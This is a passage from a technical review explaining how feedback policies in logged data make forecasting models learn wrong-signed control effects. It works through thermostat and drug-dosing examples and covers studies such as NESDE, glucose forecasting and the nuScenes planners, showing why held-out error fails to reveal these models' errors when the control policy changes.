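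Suppose a model has to forecast $y(t+1)$ from the heating alone, because nobody logged the temperature that the thermostat saw. The best linear estimate of the current temperature from the heating is $(-0.5/0.5)\,u(t) = -u(t)$. In other words, an extra unit of heating means that the room was, on average, one degree too cold. The weight that regression gives to the heating is therefore

$$0.3 + 0.95 \times (-1) = -0.65$$

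The 0.3 is the heater's effect, and the −0.95 comes from the cold that made the thermostat react. The −0.95 is larger in magnitude, so the model predicts that heating cools the room.

The next table compares four forecasts under two conditions. In the first, the thermostat runs as usual. In the second, somebody sets the heating at random for one step, with the same variance as before.

| Forecast of $y(t+1)$ | Error, thermostat running | Error, heating set at random |
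|---|---|---|
| $-0.65\,u(t)$ | 0.789 | 1.691 |
| 0 (the mean) | 1.000 | 1.285 |
| $0.3\,u(t)$ | 1.240 | 1.240 |
| $0.95\,y(t) + 0.3\,u(t)$ | 0.338 | 0.338 |

The ranking reverses among the three forecasts that don't use the temperature. While the thermostat runs, the forecast with the heater's true effect does worse than the one that ignores the heater, because it predicts a warm room exactly when the room has been cold. An analyst who chose the model with the lowest error on the log would pick the one with the wrong sign for the heater's effect, and a program using that model to warm the room would turn the heating down.

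If somebody kept setting the heating at random, nothing would pull the temperature back towards the desired level, and its variance would rise from 1 to about 3.9. This change of policy would make the temperature itself harder to forecast, on top of the model's error.

This is the bias that Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström found in naive fits to machinery under feedback. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives that when noise is large relative to the independent signal in the loop, the fitted model approaches the negative of the controller's inverse. Likewise, in the room, as the variance of $b$ shrinks towards zero, the heating implies a temperature of $-2u(t)$, which is the thermostat's rule solved for the temperature, and the regression weight falls to −1.6. Heating and temperature are then perfectly correlated, as in one of Kennaway's simulated loops, where the controller's output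 is a fixed multiple of the error.

More excitation raises the weight, but the variance of $b$ would have to exceed 1.875, seven and a half times its value here, before the weight turned positive. Recording $b$ separately in the log would be much more useful. Dividing the covariance of $y(t+1)$ with $b(t)$ by the covariance of $u(t)$ with $b(t)$ would then give $0.075/0.25 = 0.3$, the true effect. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* uses a deliberately injected signal in this way.

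### How good the temperature reading has to be

If the model is given $y(t)$ exactly, the problem disappears. Once the temperature is known, the heating adds no information about it, and the only variation left in $u(t)$ is $b(t)$, which is independent of both the temperature and the weather. The regression then returns the weights 0.95 and 0.3 from the room's own equation. The last row of the table above shows the resulting error, 0.338 under both conditions, all of it due to the weather. The thermostat still reacts to the temperature, but the data need no correction for its policy.

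An inexact reading closes only part of the leak. Suppose the thermostat sees the true temperature, but the model's thermometer adds noise with variance $s$. The heating alone leaves a variance of 0.5 in the current temperature, and the best estimate splits its trust between the two sources in proportion to their precision. The weight on the heating comes out as

$$0.3 - 0.95\,\frac{s}{0.5+s}$$

With $s = 0.1$, a tenth of the temperature's variance, the weight is 0.14, less than half the true effect. Above $s = 0.23$, the weight becomes negative. A thermometer that is good by ordinary standards can therefore give the weight the wrong sign.

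This happens only because the thermostat's thermometer is more accurate than the model's. If they share one thermometer, the weight is 0.3 however noisy the readings are. Giving the model the exact reading that the controller used can therefore help more than buying a more accurate sensor.

Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, saw a similar loss with real data. They trained classifiers to tell from people's tweets whether they were in New York or Los Angeles, using samples in which gender and city were strongly correlated. When they tested the classifiers on samples with a weaker correlation, correcting for gender raised the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, from 0.79 to 0.85. When they deliberately mislabelled 20 percent of the genders in the training data, the standard deviation of the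 scores was 0.062, compared with 0.028 when all the labels were right, so the classifier was more sensitive to the correlation. The experiment involves no control, but it shows the same weakness in corrections that rely on a badly measured confounder.

An old reading has the same drawback as a noisy one, and it is probably the more common problem. The heparin forecaster, for instance, had only a test from hours before the dose change. The equivalent in the room is a model that knows $y(t-1)$, $u(t-1)$ and $u(t)$, but not $y(t)$. The weather during the missing step leaves a variance of 0.3375 in the current temperature, and the thermostat has already responded to it. Given the older data, each extra unit of heating now implies a room about 0.505 degrees colder than expected, so the weight on $u(t)$ is

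$$0.3 - 0.95 \times 0.505 \approx -0.18$$

A perfect thermometer reading that is one step out of date is thus enough to reverse the sign of the weight on the heater setting. The wrong sign improves the forecast only modestly. Its mean squared error is 0.565, compared with 0.642 for a forecast that combines the same old reading with the true effect of the heating. If the model is given every heater setting since the last reading, the weight on the latest setting approaches −0.49 as the reading gets older.

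The same arithmetic applies to a long forecast from a single starting point. A model trained to predict tomorrow's temperatures often receives the logged heating for each hour of the day, but no temperatures after the first. The heating at noon then reveals the temperature at noon, which the model is supposed to predict. Measuring the starting temperature exactly prevents this leak at the first step of the forecast, but not at later steps.

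### Wrong signs in trained networks

Neural networks trained on building data can learn effects with the wrong sign. Jiang and Dong (2024), in *Modularized Neural Network Incorporating Physical Priors for Smart Building Control*, simulated a family house in Denver over a summer, with an air conditioner that switched on and off around a set temperature. They compared two networks that forecast the indoor temperature a day ahead in 15-minute steps. One was an LSTM, a standard network for sequences, and the other was built so that its response to cooling always had the right sign. The LSTM was slightly more accurate, but its responses to cooling contradicted physics.

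Jiang and Dong then used each network to plan the cooling. The house accumulated 89 degree-hours outside its temperature limits with the LSTM and 0.57 with the constrained network. One degree-hour is one degree outside the limits for one hour. As the room example predicts, a small advantage in accuracy was followed by failure when the model chose the control. However, the study covers one simulated house, and Jiang and Dong do not attribute the failure to a leak. They point to the narrow range of conditions in which most buildings operate and to the lack of any physical guarantee in ordinary networks.

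*Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2021) also reports an LSTM with its signs reversed, in a study of a residential building. The LSTM predicted higher temperatures with the cooling on than with the heating on. The paper attributes this to gaps in the data. People heat buildings in winter and cool them in summer, so a log contains almost no examples of heating on a hot day. The results support that explanation better than a leak. The LSTM fitted the training data more closely than the paper's constrained network did, but it had no clear advantage on the validation data. A leak should have helped on both, since the same people and thermostats produced both sets of records. However, the forecasts ran for up to three days, so the LSTM could still have inferred later temperatures from later heating, and the two causes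 may have acted together.

A wrong sign can also arise when the model does receive the confounder. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *IADD-TR*, describe a self-driving car that accelerates near its starting point and brakes near its destination. In its records, braking coincides with positions far along the road, so a model may learn that braking moves the car forward. The car's position influences both the action and the next position, but it is among the model's inputs, so by the argument above a correctly specified model with enough varied data would separate the effect of position from that of braking. Liang and colleagues attribute the error to limited data and to models that treat the transition as a single function. The car is only an illustration, but it suggests a limit to the remedy that worked for the room. Including the exact temperature was sufficient there because the regression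 had the right form and the thermostat left some excitation in the heating. If a driver always brakes at the same spot, the braking has no such excitation, and its effect cannot be learned even from a perfect record of the car's position.

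## What trained networks did in a drug-dosing simulation

The building studies found networks with wrong signs but could not show that a leak was the cause, because none of them compared different ways of choosing the heating or cooling. Belogolovsky and colleagues compared two control policies in a drug-dosing simulation. They trained four forecasters under one policy, reversed the policy, and measured the errors again.

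### The process and the four forecasters

The simulation imitates a drug that works indirectly. It has one visible signal, $Y$, which represents the blood test, and one hidden variable, which could represent the amount of drug in the body. The control acts only on the hidden variable, which then affects $Y$. Both follow linear equations with random disturbances. The measurements of $Y$ are exact but sparse and irregularly timed. A forecaster has to predict later values of $Y$ from the past measurements and the control.

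Belogolovsky and colleagues built two versions of this process. In one, a disturbed signal swings back and forth as it settles, and in the other it doesn't. Each training set contained 1,000 simulated trajectories. They repeated the test five times with different random seeds, using 1,000 fresh trajectories each time.

All four forecasters keep a *state*, a list of numbers that summarises the past, but update it differently. The LSTM updates its state once per input, and learned gates set how much of the old state it keeps. Ordinary LSTMs assume equal gaps between inputs, so Belogolovsky and colleagues gave theirs the time until the next prediction as an extra input.

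*GRU-ODE-Bayes* (De Brouwer, Arany and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model of the same name that uses two networks. One defines a differential equation that moves the state continuously between measurements, and the other corrects the state whenever a measurement arrives. *Modeling Irregular Time Series with Continuous Recurrent Units* (Schirmer, Eltayeb and colleagues, 2021) introduced the continuous recurrent unit (CRU), which has simpler internal dynamics. A network translates each measurement into a state that follows a linear equation. A Kalman filter, a classical formula, then weighs the new measurement against the current estimate according to how uncertain each is.

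NESDE, Belogolovsky and colleagues' own model, also combines a linear equation with a Kalman filter. A separate network adjusts the equation to the patient and updates it at intervals. Within each interval, the state $X$ follows

$$dX = [A(X-\alpha) + Bu]\,dt + dW$$

Here $\alpha$ is the resting level, $A$ describes how the state returns to it, $B$ is the effect of the control $u$, and $W$ is random disturbance. Under *decoupling*, the control can change the predicted state, but only a measurement of $Y$ can serve as evidence about the state and correct the model's estimate. Belogolovsky and colleagues gave GRU-ODE-Bayes and the CRU the control as part of the measurement, so these networks could use it as a clue to $Y$.

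### Reversing the dosing rule

In the training data the control followed $u = b - 0.5\,Y$, where $b$ was a random amount between 0 and 0.5 that changed ten times per trajectory. For the changed-policy test, Belogolovsky and colleagues used $u = b + 0.5\,Y$. The control's effect on the hidden variable stayed the same. The mean squared errors were:

| Forecaster | Oscillating, training policy | Oscillating, new policy | Non-oscillating, training policy | Non-oscillating, new policy |
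|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.230 | 0.589 | 0.381 | 2.354 |
| GRU-ODE-Bayes | 0.182 | 0.361 | 0.219 | 0.355 |
| CRU | 0.233 | 0.584 | 0.231 | 0.541 |
| NESDE | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.222 | 0.332 |

In the oscillating process, the new policy multiplied the errors of the LSTM and the CRU by about 2.5 and doubled GRU-ODE-Bayes's error. NESDE's error rose by about 1 percent. Under the training policy, the errors of NESDE and GRU-ODE-Bayes had differed by only 0.006.

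NESDE had much less of an advantage on the non-oscillating process. GRU-ODE-Bayes was slightly better under the training policy. When the policy changed, error rose by 50 percent for NESDE and 62 percent for GRU-ODE-Bayes, which left them 0.023 apart. The LSTM did very badly, but its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.84.

NESDE's rise to 0.332 needs an explanation, because a model of this form with exactly the right coefficients would have the same error under any policy. The control is known, so it enters the process and the forecast in the same way and disappears from the difference between them:

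$$d(X-\hat{X}) = A(X-\hat{X})\,dt + dW$$

NESDE must therefore have learned the non-oscillating equation imperfectly. The training policy may have biased the coefficients, as it did for the room heater, or 1,000 trajectories may have been too few. Small errors may also matter more under the new rule if a control that rises with $Y$ drives the process outside its usual range.

A leak probably doesn't explain most of the damage in this test. Belogolovsky and colleagues write that the control carried extra information about $Y$ between measurements in two other tests, described below, but they do not write this about this one. Thin excitation is another possible cause. The variance of $b$ is $0.5^2/12$, or about 0.021. If $Y$ had a variance of 1, the reaction term $0.5\,Y$ would have a variance of 0.25, twelve times as much. The training data would then contain few moments when both $Y$ and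 the control were high, while the new policy produces such moments constantly. A flexible network can fit the training data well and still make wrong predictions at those moments.

The rankings also don't look like the result of a leak. In both processes, the two models with the lowest errors under the training policy also had the lowest errors under the new one. The linear calculations in the previous section suggested the opposite, that the models which gained most from the control would lose most when the policy changed.

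### When the control follows the target between measurements

That reversal did appear in a harder test, where measurements came at regular intervals and the control followed the exact value of $Y$ at every moment, even when the forecasters had no measurement. The training policy was $u = b - 0.8\,Y$ and the new policy was $u = b + 0.8\,Y$.

Such a control works almost like a second measurement of $Y$. Suppose a measurement gives $Y = 1$, and the control then rises by 0.4 while $b$ stays constant. Under the training policy, $Y$ must have fallen by 0.5, so a network that has learned the rule forecasts 0.5, which is correct. Under the new policy, the same rise in the control means $Y$ has increased to 1.5. The network still forecasts 0.5, so its error is 1, twice the error from repeating the last measurement.

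GRU-ODE-Bayes and an LSTM that made many predictions between measurements had very low errors under the training policy, and the CRU's error was only slightly higher. Belogolovsky and colleagues found that the more accurate a model had been under that policy, the worse it became under the new one, except for NESDE, which stayed accurate.

Belogolovsky and colleagues trained LSTMs to make 1, 8 or 50 predictions per measurement. The version that made one coped well with the change of policy because it received the control only when it also received the exact value of $Y$. At those moments the control could reveal $b$ but nothing more about $Y$, just as the heating revealed nothing about the room once the model had the thermostat's reading. In a related test with a slope of 0.5, where the control also carried information about $Y$ between measurements, the LSTMs that made fewer predictions again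 coped well, while the change did the most harm to the LSTM that made the most predictions and the two differential-equation models. But an LSTM that predicts only at measurement times is little use to a doctor who wants a forecast between blood tests.

Belogolovsky and colleagues write that NESDE does not ignore the information in the control. This seems to conflict with its equation, in which the control cannot correct the estimate of the state. The information could still affect the model during training by distorting $B$, so that the control's supposed effect reflects what the control reveals about the state. NESDE's accuracy under the new policy suggests that any such distortion was small.

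### How much the simulation can support

The simulated process suits NESDE unusually well because it is linear, and NESDE assumes linear dynamics within each interval. Belogolovsky and colleagues prove that NESDE's forecasts are optimal when the process follows NESDE's equation and the coefficients are right, but they warn that these assumptions are restrictive. A drug whose effect levels off at high doses would violate them. The oscillating version also put the CRU at a disadvantage because, according to Belogolovsky and colleagues, its internal dynamics cannot oscillate.

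GRU-ODE-Bayes may also have done worse than it could have because of how it received the control signal. De Brouwer and colleagues write that control signals, such as daily drug doses in a clinical trial, can be fed directly into the differential equation. Belogolovsky and colleagues instead added the control to the measurements. Much of the network's training then went into predicting the control, so they removed the control from the training score. They acknowledge that the mixture still caused timing problems, since most inputs contained a control value and no measurement. Feeding the control into the equation might have produced a stronger baseline, although a network can still use the control as a clue when it receives it as a separate input.

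The experiments also do not isolate the effect of decoupling, because NESDE differs from the other models in several other ways and Belogolovsky and colleagues did not test a version without decoupling. NESDE also learned reliably from as few as 100 trajectories, while the other models got much worse on small training sets. Some of its robustness may therefore come from its simple linear structure, which leaves fewer ways to fit the data wrongly.

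The harder test is the closest to a true leak, but Belogolovsky and colleagues report its errors only in a graph, which is better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the effect. Also, few doctors could track a patient's clotting time continuously and exactly.

NESDE also had the lowest errors on real hospital records. On the heparin records, its mean squared error was 411, compared with 450 for the CRU, 482 for the LSTM and 491 for GRU-ODE-Bayes. On 3,564 stretches of treatment with vancomycin, an antibiotic that is toxic in excess, NESDE's error was 70.7 and the CRU's was 76.4, with a reported uncertainty of about 12 on each. In both benchmarks, the test data came from the same dosing policy as the training data, so the results don't measure how well the models predict under a changed policy.

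The heparin result may have little to do with decoupling. When Belogolovsky and colleagues blanked out the facts about each patient, NESDE's error rose from 411 to 530, which is higher than the error of any of the three competing methods when they had those facts.

### Tests of changed dosing in 2026

In *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing*, Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues (2026) varied how doses were assigned in the training data and kept the test regimens the same. They simulated 200 patients, half on 400 mg of a drug and half on 800 mg, with six blood samples each. In one version, they assigned the higher dose at random. In the other, the higher dose went mostly to patients who eliminate the drug quickly, much as doctors adjust doses in practice. The models then predicted total drug exposure under five regimens absent from training.

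The median error of an existing neural model in which the dose enters the learned dynamics rose from 14.4 percent with random doses to 32.4 percent with adjusted ones, although its fit to the training regimen barely changed. The median error of Maurel and colleagues' own "dose-event" model rose from 10.9 to 12.3 percent. In that model, as in NESDE, a dose adds to the drug part of the state without changing the model's description of the patient.

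Patients on 800 mg cleared the drug faster, so the two groups had similar exposure, and doubling the dose seemed to have little effect. The older model therefore learned a dose response about half as strong as the true one. For patients observed on 800 mg, it overestimated exposure at 350 mg by a median of 88 percent, compared with 8 percent for the dose-event model.

Maurel and colleagues also ran a kind of comparison that the 2023 work lacks. When they also gave the dose to the part of the dose-event model that describes the patient, the model's learned dose response flattened in the same way. This is more direct evidence for decoupling than anything in the NESDE experiments, although it also comes from a linear simulator. On a more realistic simulator with randomly chosen doses and six samples per patient, the dose-event model was no better than the older one.

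In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) trained glucose forecasters on 70 virtual adults in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts. A version of Control-IQ, a commercial program that adjusts insulin pumps automatically, chose the doses. For 20 other virtual adults, Namazi and Shakeri changed the future insulin plan but kept the patient, history and meals the same. They multiplied the background insulin rate by factors from 0 to 4, or added extra doses, and compared predicted and simulated glucose over the next four hours.

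When the background insulin rate changed, several forecasters, including both linear and deep models, predicted the wrong direction of glucose change in more than 90 percent of cases. During training, the forecasters had received the whole future insulin plan. Control-IQ had set the later rates in that plan after seeing later glucose readings, so the forecasters could infer future glucose from the plan, just as a model could infer the noon temperature from the noon heating. Several models were better at predicting which way extra single doses would move glucose, but they still often chose doses that led to a higher simulated glucose risk.

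Iyer (2026), in *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen*, reports that models predicted changes in the wrong direction in a simulation where doctors give sicker patients more of a drug. For a dose above the training range, a world model predicted −2.19 times the true change, and LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, predicted −2.96 times. When the simulated doctors dosed at random, every model predicted close to the true change, which suggests that the dosing policy caused the error. Adding rules about how a dose can act gave the world model the right sign, but it then predicted only 6 percent of the true change.

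Iyer also found both patterns from the 2023 experiments. Across all the models, those that forecast better under ordinary treatment also forecast better under new doses. But among versions of the same world model, this relation reversed when doses followed severity, with a rank correlation of −0.40 (95 percent interval −0.66 to −0.06). The reversal is fairly clear, but its strength is uncertain.

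*CAETC* (2026) varied the strength of confounding in a simulator of lung-cancer treatment. A plain LSTM performed well compared with methods designed for what-if prediction when confounding was weak. Under strong confounding, only the two versions of the paper's own model remained stable.

Large pretrained forecasters also struggle with unfamiliar treatments. *CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them without further training. Errors rose in 52 of 54 comparisons when the future included doses, policies or other inputs absent from the same series' history. None of the six had been fitted to logs from the policies in question, so these failures are better evidence of poor extrapolation than of leaks.

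Forecasts have yet to be tested in real patients under a new dosing policy. Zare, Zare and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction*, used simulators of cancer, HIV and warfarin treatment to check forecasts under alternative treatments, but with intensive-care records they could check only the treatments that patients had received. Maurel and colleagues came somewhat closer by studying 32 kidney-transplant patients, whose dose changed by at least 20 percent between visits in 51 of 91 pairs. The dose-event model, adjusted using data from the other patients, predicted exposure at the next visit with a median error of 21.6 percent, compared with 23.4 percent when exposure was assumed to stay the same. Doctors had chosen those doses in their usual way, so even this small advantage was measured under the old policy.

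## Why held-out data passes the faulty model

The kidney-transplant study could test its forecasts only on doses that doctors had chosen in their usual way. Most developers have the same problem, because the error they measure on held-out data estimates only the model's error under the policy that produced the log.

A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the model's error, but only under the training policy. In the linear example, the model forecasts a clotting time $Y$ from a bedside reading $X$ and a change in dose $U$ as $\tfrac{2}{7}X - \tfrac{5}{7}U$. Its true error under the training policy is 1/7, or 0.143. If the noise is Gaussian, the held-out error on $n$ independent records has a standard error of $0.143\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.014 for 200 records and 0.0014 for 20,000. A developer with 20,000 records can be very sure of the 0.143, but the error will be 0.633 if a fixed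 schedule then replaces the doctor.

### Two processes with identical logs

Process A is the linear example. The control reacts to the target, with $U = -0.8\,Y + b$, where $Y$ has variance 1 and $b$ has variance 0.16. In process B, the control causes the target. For example, $U$ could be the dose of a drug that speeds up clotting. Somebody picks $U$ with variance 0.8 without looking at the patient, and then $Y = -U + v$, where $v$ has variance 0.2. In both processes, the bedside reading is $X = Y + e$, where $e$ has variance 0.5, and all the noise terms are Gaussian, independent and centred on zero.

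| | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of $U$ | 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance of $Y$ | 1 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 |
| Covariance of $U$ and $Y$ | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Held-out error of the model | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Error when somebody sets $U$ at random, with variance 0.8 | 0.959 | 0.143 |

Variances and covariances determine a zero-mean Gaussian distribution, so $U$ and $Y$ have the same joint distribution in A and B. The reading $X$ adds the same noise to $Y$ in both, so the three columns of the log also have the same joint distribution. Training on either log therefore gives the same model with the same held-out error.

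Setting $U$ at random changes nothing in B, because that is how people chose it already. In A it cuts the tie between $U$ and $Y$, and the error becomes

$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{7}\right)^2 + 0.5\left(\tfrac{2}{7}\right)^2 + 0.8\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^2 = \tfrac{25+2+20}{49} \approx 0.959$$

That is barely better than always guessing the mean, which gives an error of 1. Dropping the control as a precaution isn't safe either. A forecast from $X$ alone has an error of 0.333 in both processes, which is a large improvement in A after the change but more than twice the necessary error in B.

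The argument applies to every procedure whose only input is the log. Any set of $n$ records is equally probable under A and B, so cross-validation, a significance test or a network trained to spot leaks must give each answer equally often under both. If a detector flags 95 percent of logs from A, it also flags 95 percent of logs from B, where there is no leak. Splitting the log at random doesn't help, since each part has the same distribution as the whole.

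To tell the two processes apart, someone has to use an outside fact or change the policy. A pharmacologist knows that heparin lengthens clotting time, which rules out B for heparin. A timestamp showing that the dose changed a minute before the blood sample also rules it out, because the drug had no time to act. If the noise isn't Gaussian, the two processes can leave different patterns in the log, but an analyst can interpret them only by making an assumption from outside the log about the form of the relation, such as that it is linear with independent noise.

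The coin-flip example near the start also had two identical logs, but its action copied the coin exactly. In process A, a fifth of the control's variance is independent of the target, yet the logs are still identical. Excitation therefore doesn't protect a model that lacks an exact record of what the doctor reacted to.

### Tuning on the same data

Developers also use held-out data to choose between models. Suppose a developer is uneasy about the dose, adds a penalty that shrinks its weight, and picks the penalty's strength by held-out error. The next table shows the candidates in process A, with the weight on $X$ refitted for each.

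| Share of the full weight on $U$ | Held-out error | Error at slope 0 | Error at slope +0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.352 | 0.495 |
| 1/2 | 0.190 | 0.408 | 0.789 |
| 3/4 | 0.155 | 0.502 | 1.216 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.633 | 1.776 |

The search selects the model in the bottom row, which has no penalty and has the highest error after either change of policy. The same thing happens when developers choose the architecture, the inputs and when to stop training, because any option that extracts more of the leak scores better. In the non-oscillating simulation by Belogolovsky and colleagues, a developer who chose by same-policy error would have picked GRU-ODE-Bayes, although NESDE did better under the new dosing rule.

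Even studies of shortcuts select models this way. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) picks the best model in each round of cross-validation by ordinary validation loss, then tests the chosen models on images in which the misleading correlation is absent or reversed. The final test can show that a chosen model is fragile, but the selection step may already have rejected a more robust one.

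### Uncertainty estimates that stay small

Many forecasting models also output an uncertainty estimate. In the linear example, the variance of $Y$ given $X$ and $U$ is 1/7, or about 0.143, for all values of the inputs, so a well-calibrated model outputs that variance with every forecast. It still does when the slope flips to +0.8, although its true mean squared error is then 1.776. An interval of ±0.74 around the forecast contains the true value 95 percent of the time on held-out data, but only 65 percent of the time at slope 0 and 42 percent at slope +0.8.

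Recalibrating on held-out data would not change the intervals, because they are already right on those data. After the flip, each input would still look normal by itself, because the variance of $X$ stays at 1.5 and that of $U$ at 0.8. Only the correlation between them changes, from −0.73 to +0.73.

Robot planners often use a more elaborate safeguard, a score that should rise when the model faces an unfamiliar situation. Engineers use held-out data to set the alarm threshold so that a chosen share of ordinary cases, say 90 percent, scores below it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* that this share is guaranteed for new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the held-out data, and that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a new policy.

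Yu and colleagues trained a world model on collision-free drives of a simulated vehicle around an obstacle. The log contains many moments close to the obstacle, but the steering there varies little because other steering would have ended in a crash. The model therefore underestimated how much steering matters near the obstacle. Yu and colleagues then moved the steering progressively further from what was in the log. One score, the distance to the nearest training examples, stayed below the 90 percent threshold on average over the whole range. Another, the disagreement among several separately trained models, sometimes fell as the steering became less familiar, because the models shared a bias. A third score reacted more, but it still passed some dangerous steering. The cause here is the lack of variety in the steering, which doesn't require a leak. A leak would defeat such scores for a similar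 reason, because a forecast can look like the training data and still be wrong.

### Splits that can help

A random split leaves the same treatment policy in the training and held-out data. A split by patient stops a model from doing better by recognising patients from the training data, but the policy is still the same in both sets if the same doctors treated both groups.

A split by site, period or decision-maker can reveal more, because people in the held-out group may have chosen controls under a different policy. Suppose a developer trains a model at one hospital and tests it at a second. In process B, the model's error at the second hospital is 0.143 however its staff choose doses, because the forecast misses by $\tfrac{5}{7}v - \tfrac{2}{7}e$ and neither term depends on the policy. In process A, the error depends on how strongly the second hospital's doctors react to clotting. A rise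 in error at the second hospital can therefore distinguish the two processes, which no amount of data from the first hospital could do.

Testing at a second hospital works only if its policy differs enough from the first hospital's. If both follow the same national guideline, the second may provide little more than extra data from the same policy. If the second hospital's slope is −0.5, the rise in the leaky model's error is a warning, but the model still beats the bedside reading alone, so a developer who chooses the model with the lower error would choose it again. If the second hospital used a fixed schedule, the developer would no longer choose the leaky model.

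Everything else should also stay the same, because sicker patients or a different laboratory machine at the second hospital could also explain the rise. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a study of detectors for faked speech, distinguishes a shift in conditions, which degrades almost any model, from a broken shortcut, which hurts only the models that rely on it. The developer can therefore run a second model without the control. If both models get worse by a similar amount, the patients or the machine are the more likely cause. If only the model with the control gets worse, there is good reason to suspect a leak, though a more potent batch of the drug would produce the same pattern.

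Splitting by period makes sense when something changed on a known date, such as the protocol or the dosing software. If the regime didn't change, holding out the last three months mostly tests for drift in the patients. Splitting by decision-maker works well for a boiler that a thermostat controls on weekdays and a caretaker controls on Sundays. It is riskier in a hospital, where senior doctors may see the hardest cases, so the patients would differ as well as the doctors.

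The held-out data also needs enough records under the unusual policy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared corrections for image classifiers, using a validation score that averaged accuracy over groups, including rare ones in which the misleading correlation doesn't hold. The validation scores substantially overestimated the test scores, and in one case the selected setting generalised worse than another candidate. The study attributes this to the scarcity of the rare groups in the validation set. A hospital split with forty patients on the unusual protocol could have the same problem.

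### What excitation decides

In process A, the model couldn't see the state that the doctor reacted to. A recent theorem concerns the opposite case, where the observations reveal the state completely, and shows that held-out error can mislead even then. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, consider a world model that has to learn how a state $z$ responds to an action $a$ when

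$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + \xi_t$$

The state and action are jointly Gaussian, and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise. Instead of $z$ itself, the model receives an observation, such as an image, that distorts the state in an unknown way without losing information. It learns its own description of the state by predicting the next one.

The theorem measures excitation by $\rho$, the variance left in the action once the state is known. With several controls, $\rho$ is the smallest such variance in any direction. If $\rho$ is above zero and a second condition guarantees that the true state is easier to predict than any nonlinear distortion of it, a perfectly trained model recovers the state, up to a rotation or reflection, and the effect of every action.

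If $\rho$ is zero, the effects of state and action can't be separated. The heated room shows why. Its temperature follows $y(t+1) = 0.95\,y(t) + 0.3\,u(t) + w(t)$. If people never touch the heater, the thermostat's rule is exactly $u(t) = -0.5\,y(t)$, and the log contains only the combined relation $y(t+1) = 0.80\,y(t) + w(t)$. These three models all fit it equally well:

| Weight on temperature | Weight on heating | Combined |
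|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | −0.6 | 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 |

According to the second model, heating has no effect, and according to the third, it cools the room.

Real logs usually have a little excitation. By the theorem, for any small $\delta$, some model then has an error only $\delta$ above the minimum under the training policy but an error of $\delta/\rho$ on what-if predictions. To prove this for a single control, let $\mu(z)$ be the usual action in state $z$, and add a mistake $c\,(a-\mu(z))$ to the correct forecast. Under the training policy, the action varies around $\mu(z)$ with variance $\rho$, so the mistake adds $c^2\rho$ to the mean squared error. If somebody varies the action around $\mu(z)$ with variance 1, the mistake adds $c^2$, which is $1/\rho$ times as much.

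Zhang and colleagues apply this to a policy that mixes a fixed reaction to the state with fresh noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $\rho = \sigma^2$, so the factor is $1/\sigma^2$. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the what-if error can be a hundred times as large as a training error too small to notice. For the room with its occasional manual adjustments, where $b$ has variance 0.25, the factor is only 4.

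The networks received two-dimensional states through four kinds of distortion, such as a spiral. Zhang and colleagues trained on 100,000 transitions at a time and raised $\sigma$ in steps from 0 to 1, with five runs for each distortion. They kept the overall spread of the actions constant, so raising $\sigma$ increased only the share unrelated to the state. With no fresh noise, the networks predicted accurately for actions from the training policy but badly for actions from a broader distribution, and they estimated both $A$ and $B$ incorrectly. All of these errors shrank as $\sigma$ rose.

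Each network was then tested on planning. For each of 180 goals known to be reachable, it had to choose from 210 sequences of six actions the one that would bring the state closest to the goal. The chosen sequences often ended far from where the network had predicted when there was little excitation, but these misses almost disappeared when there was plenty.

The factor $1/\rho$ comes from a model built to exploit the weakest direction. A trained network may do better, and since the theorem sets no upper limit, it could also do worse. The experiments support the trend but not the exact factor, because their what-if actions didn't match the theorem's. These results are all for linear dynamics with Gaussian noise.

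A developer can close the leak by recording more of what the doctor saw. But the better the record explains the dose, the less unexplained variation in the dose is left for learning the drug's effect.

### Driving planners and recorded drives

Self-driving research ran into a version of this problem on a large scale. A planner is a model that outputs the path a car should take over the next few seconds. The usual test on nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded driving scenes, measured the average distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took.

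In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network that received only the car's own recent motion and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight, with no camera or laser scanner data. The table compares it with two well-known planners that use cameras.

| Planner and inputs | Average distance from the recorded path |
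|---|---|
| Small network: past path | 0.97 m |
| The same, with acceleration | 0.49 m |
| The same, with speed and turning rate | 0.35 m |
| The same, with the command | 0.29 m |
| VAD-Base: cameras, the car's motion and the command | 0.37 m |
| UniAD: cameras and the command | 1.03 m |

A network with no view of the road had the lowest error. Zhai and colleagues call the network an "impractical toy" and present its result as evidence against the test.

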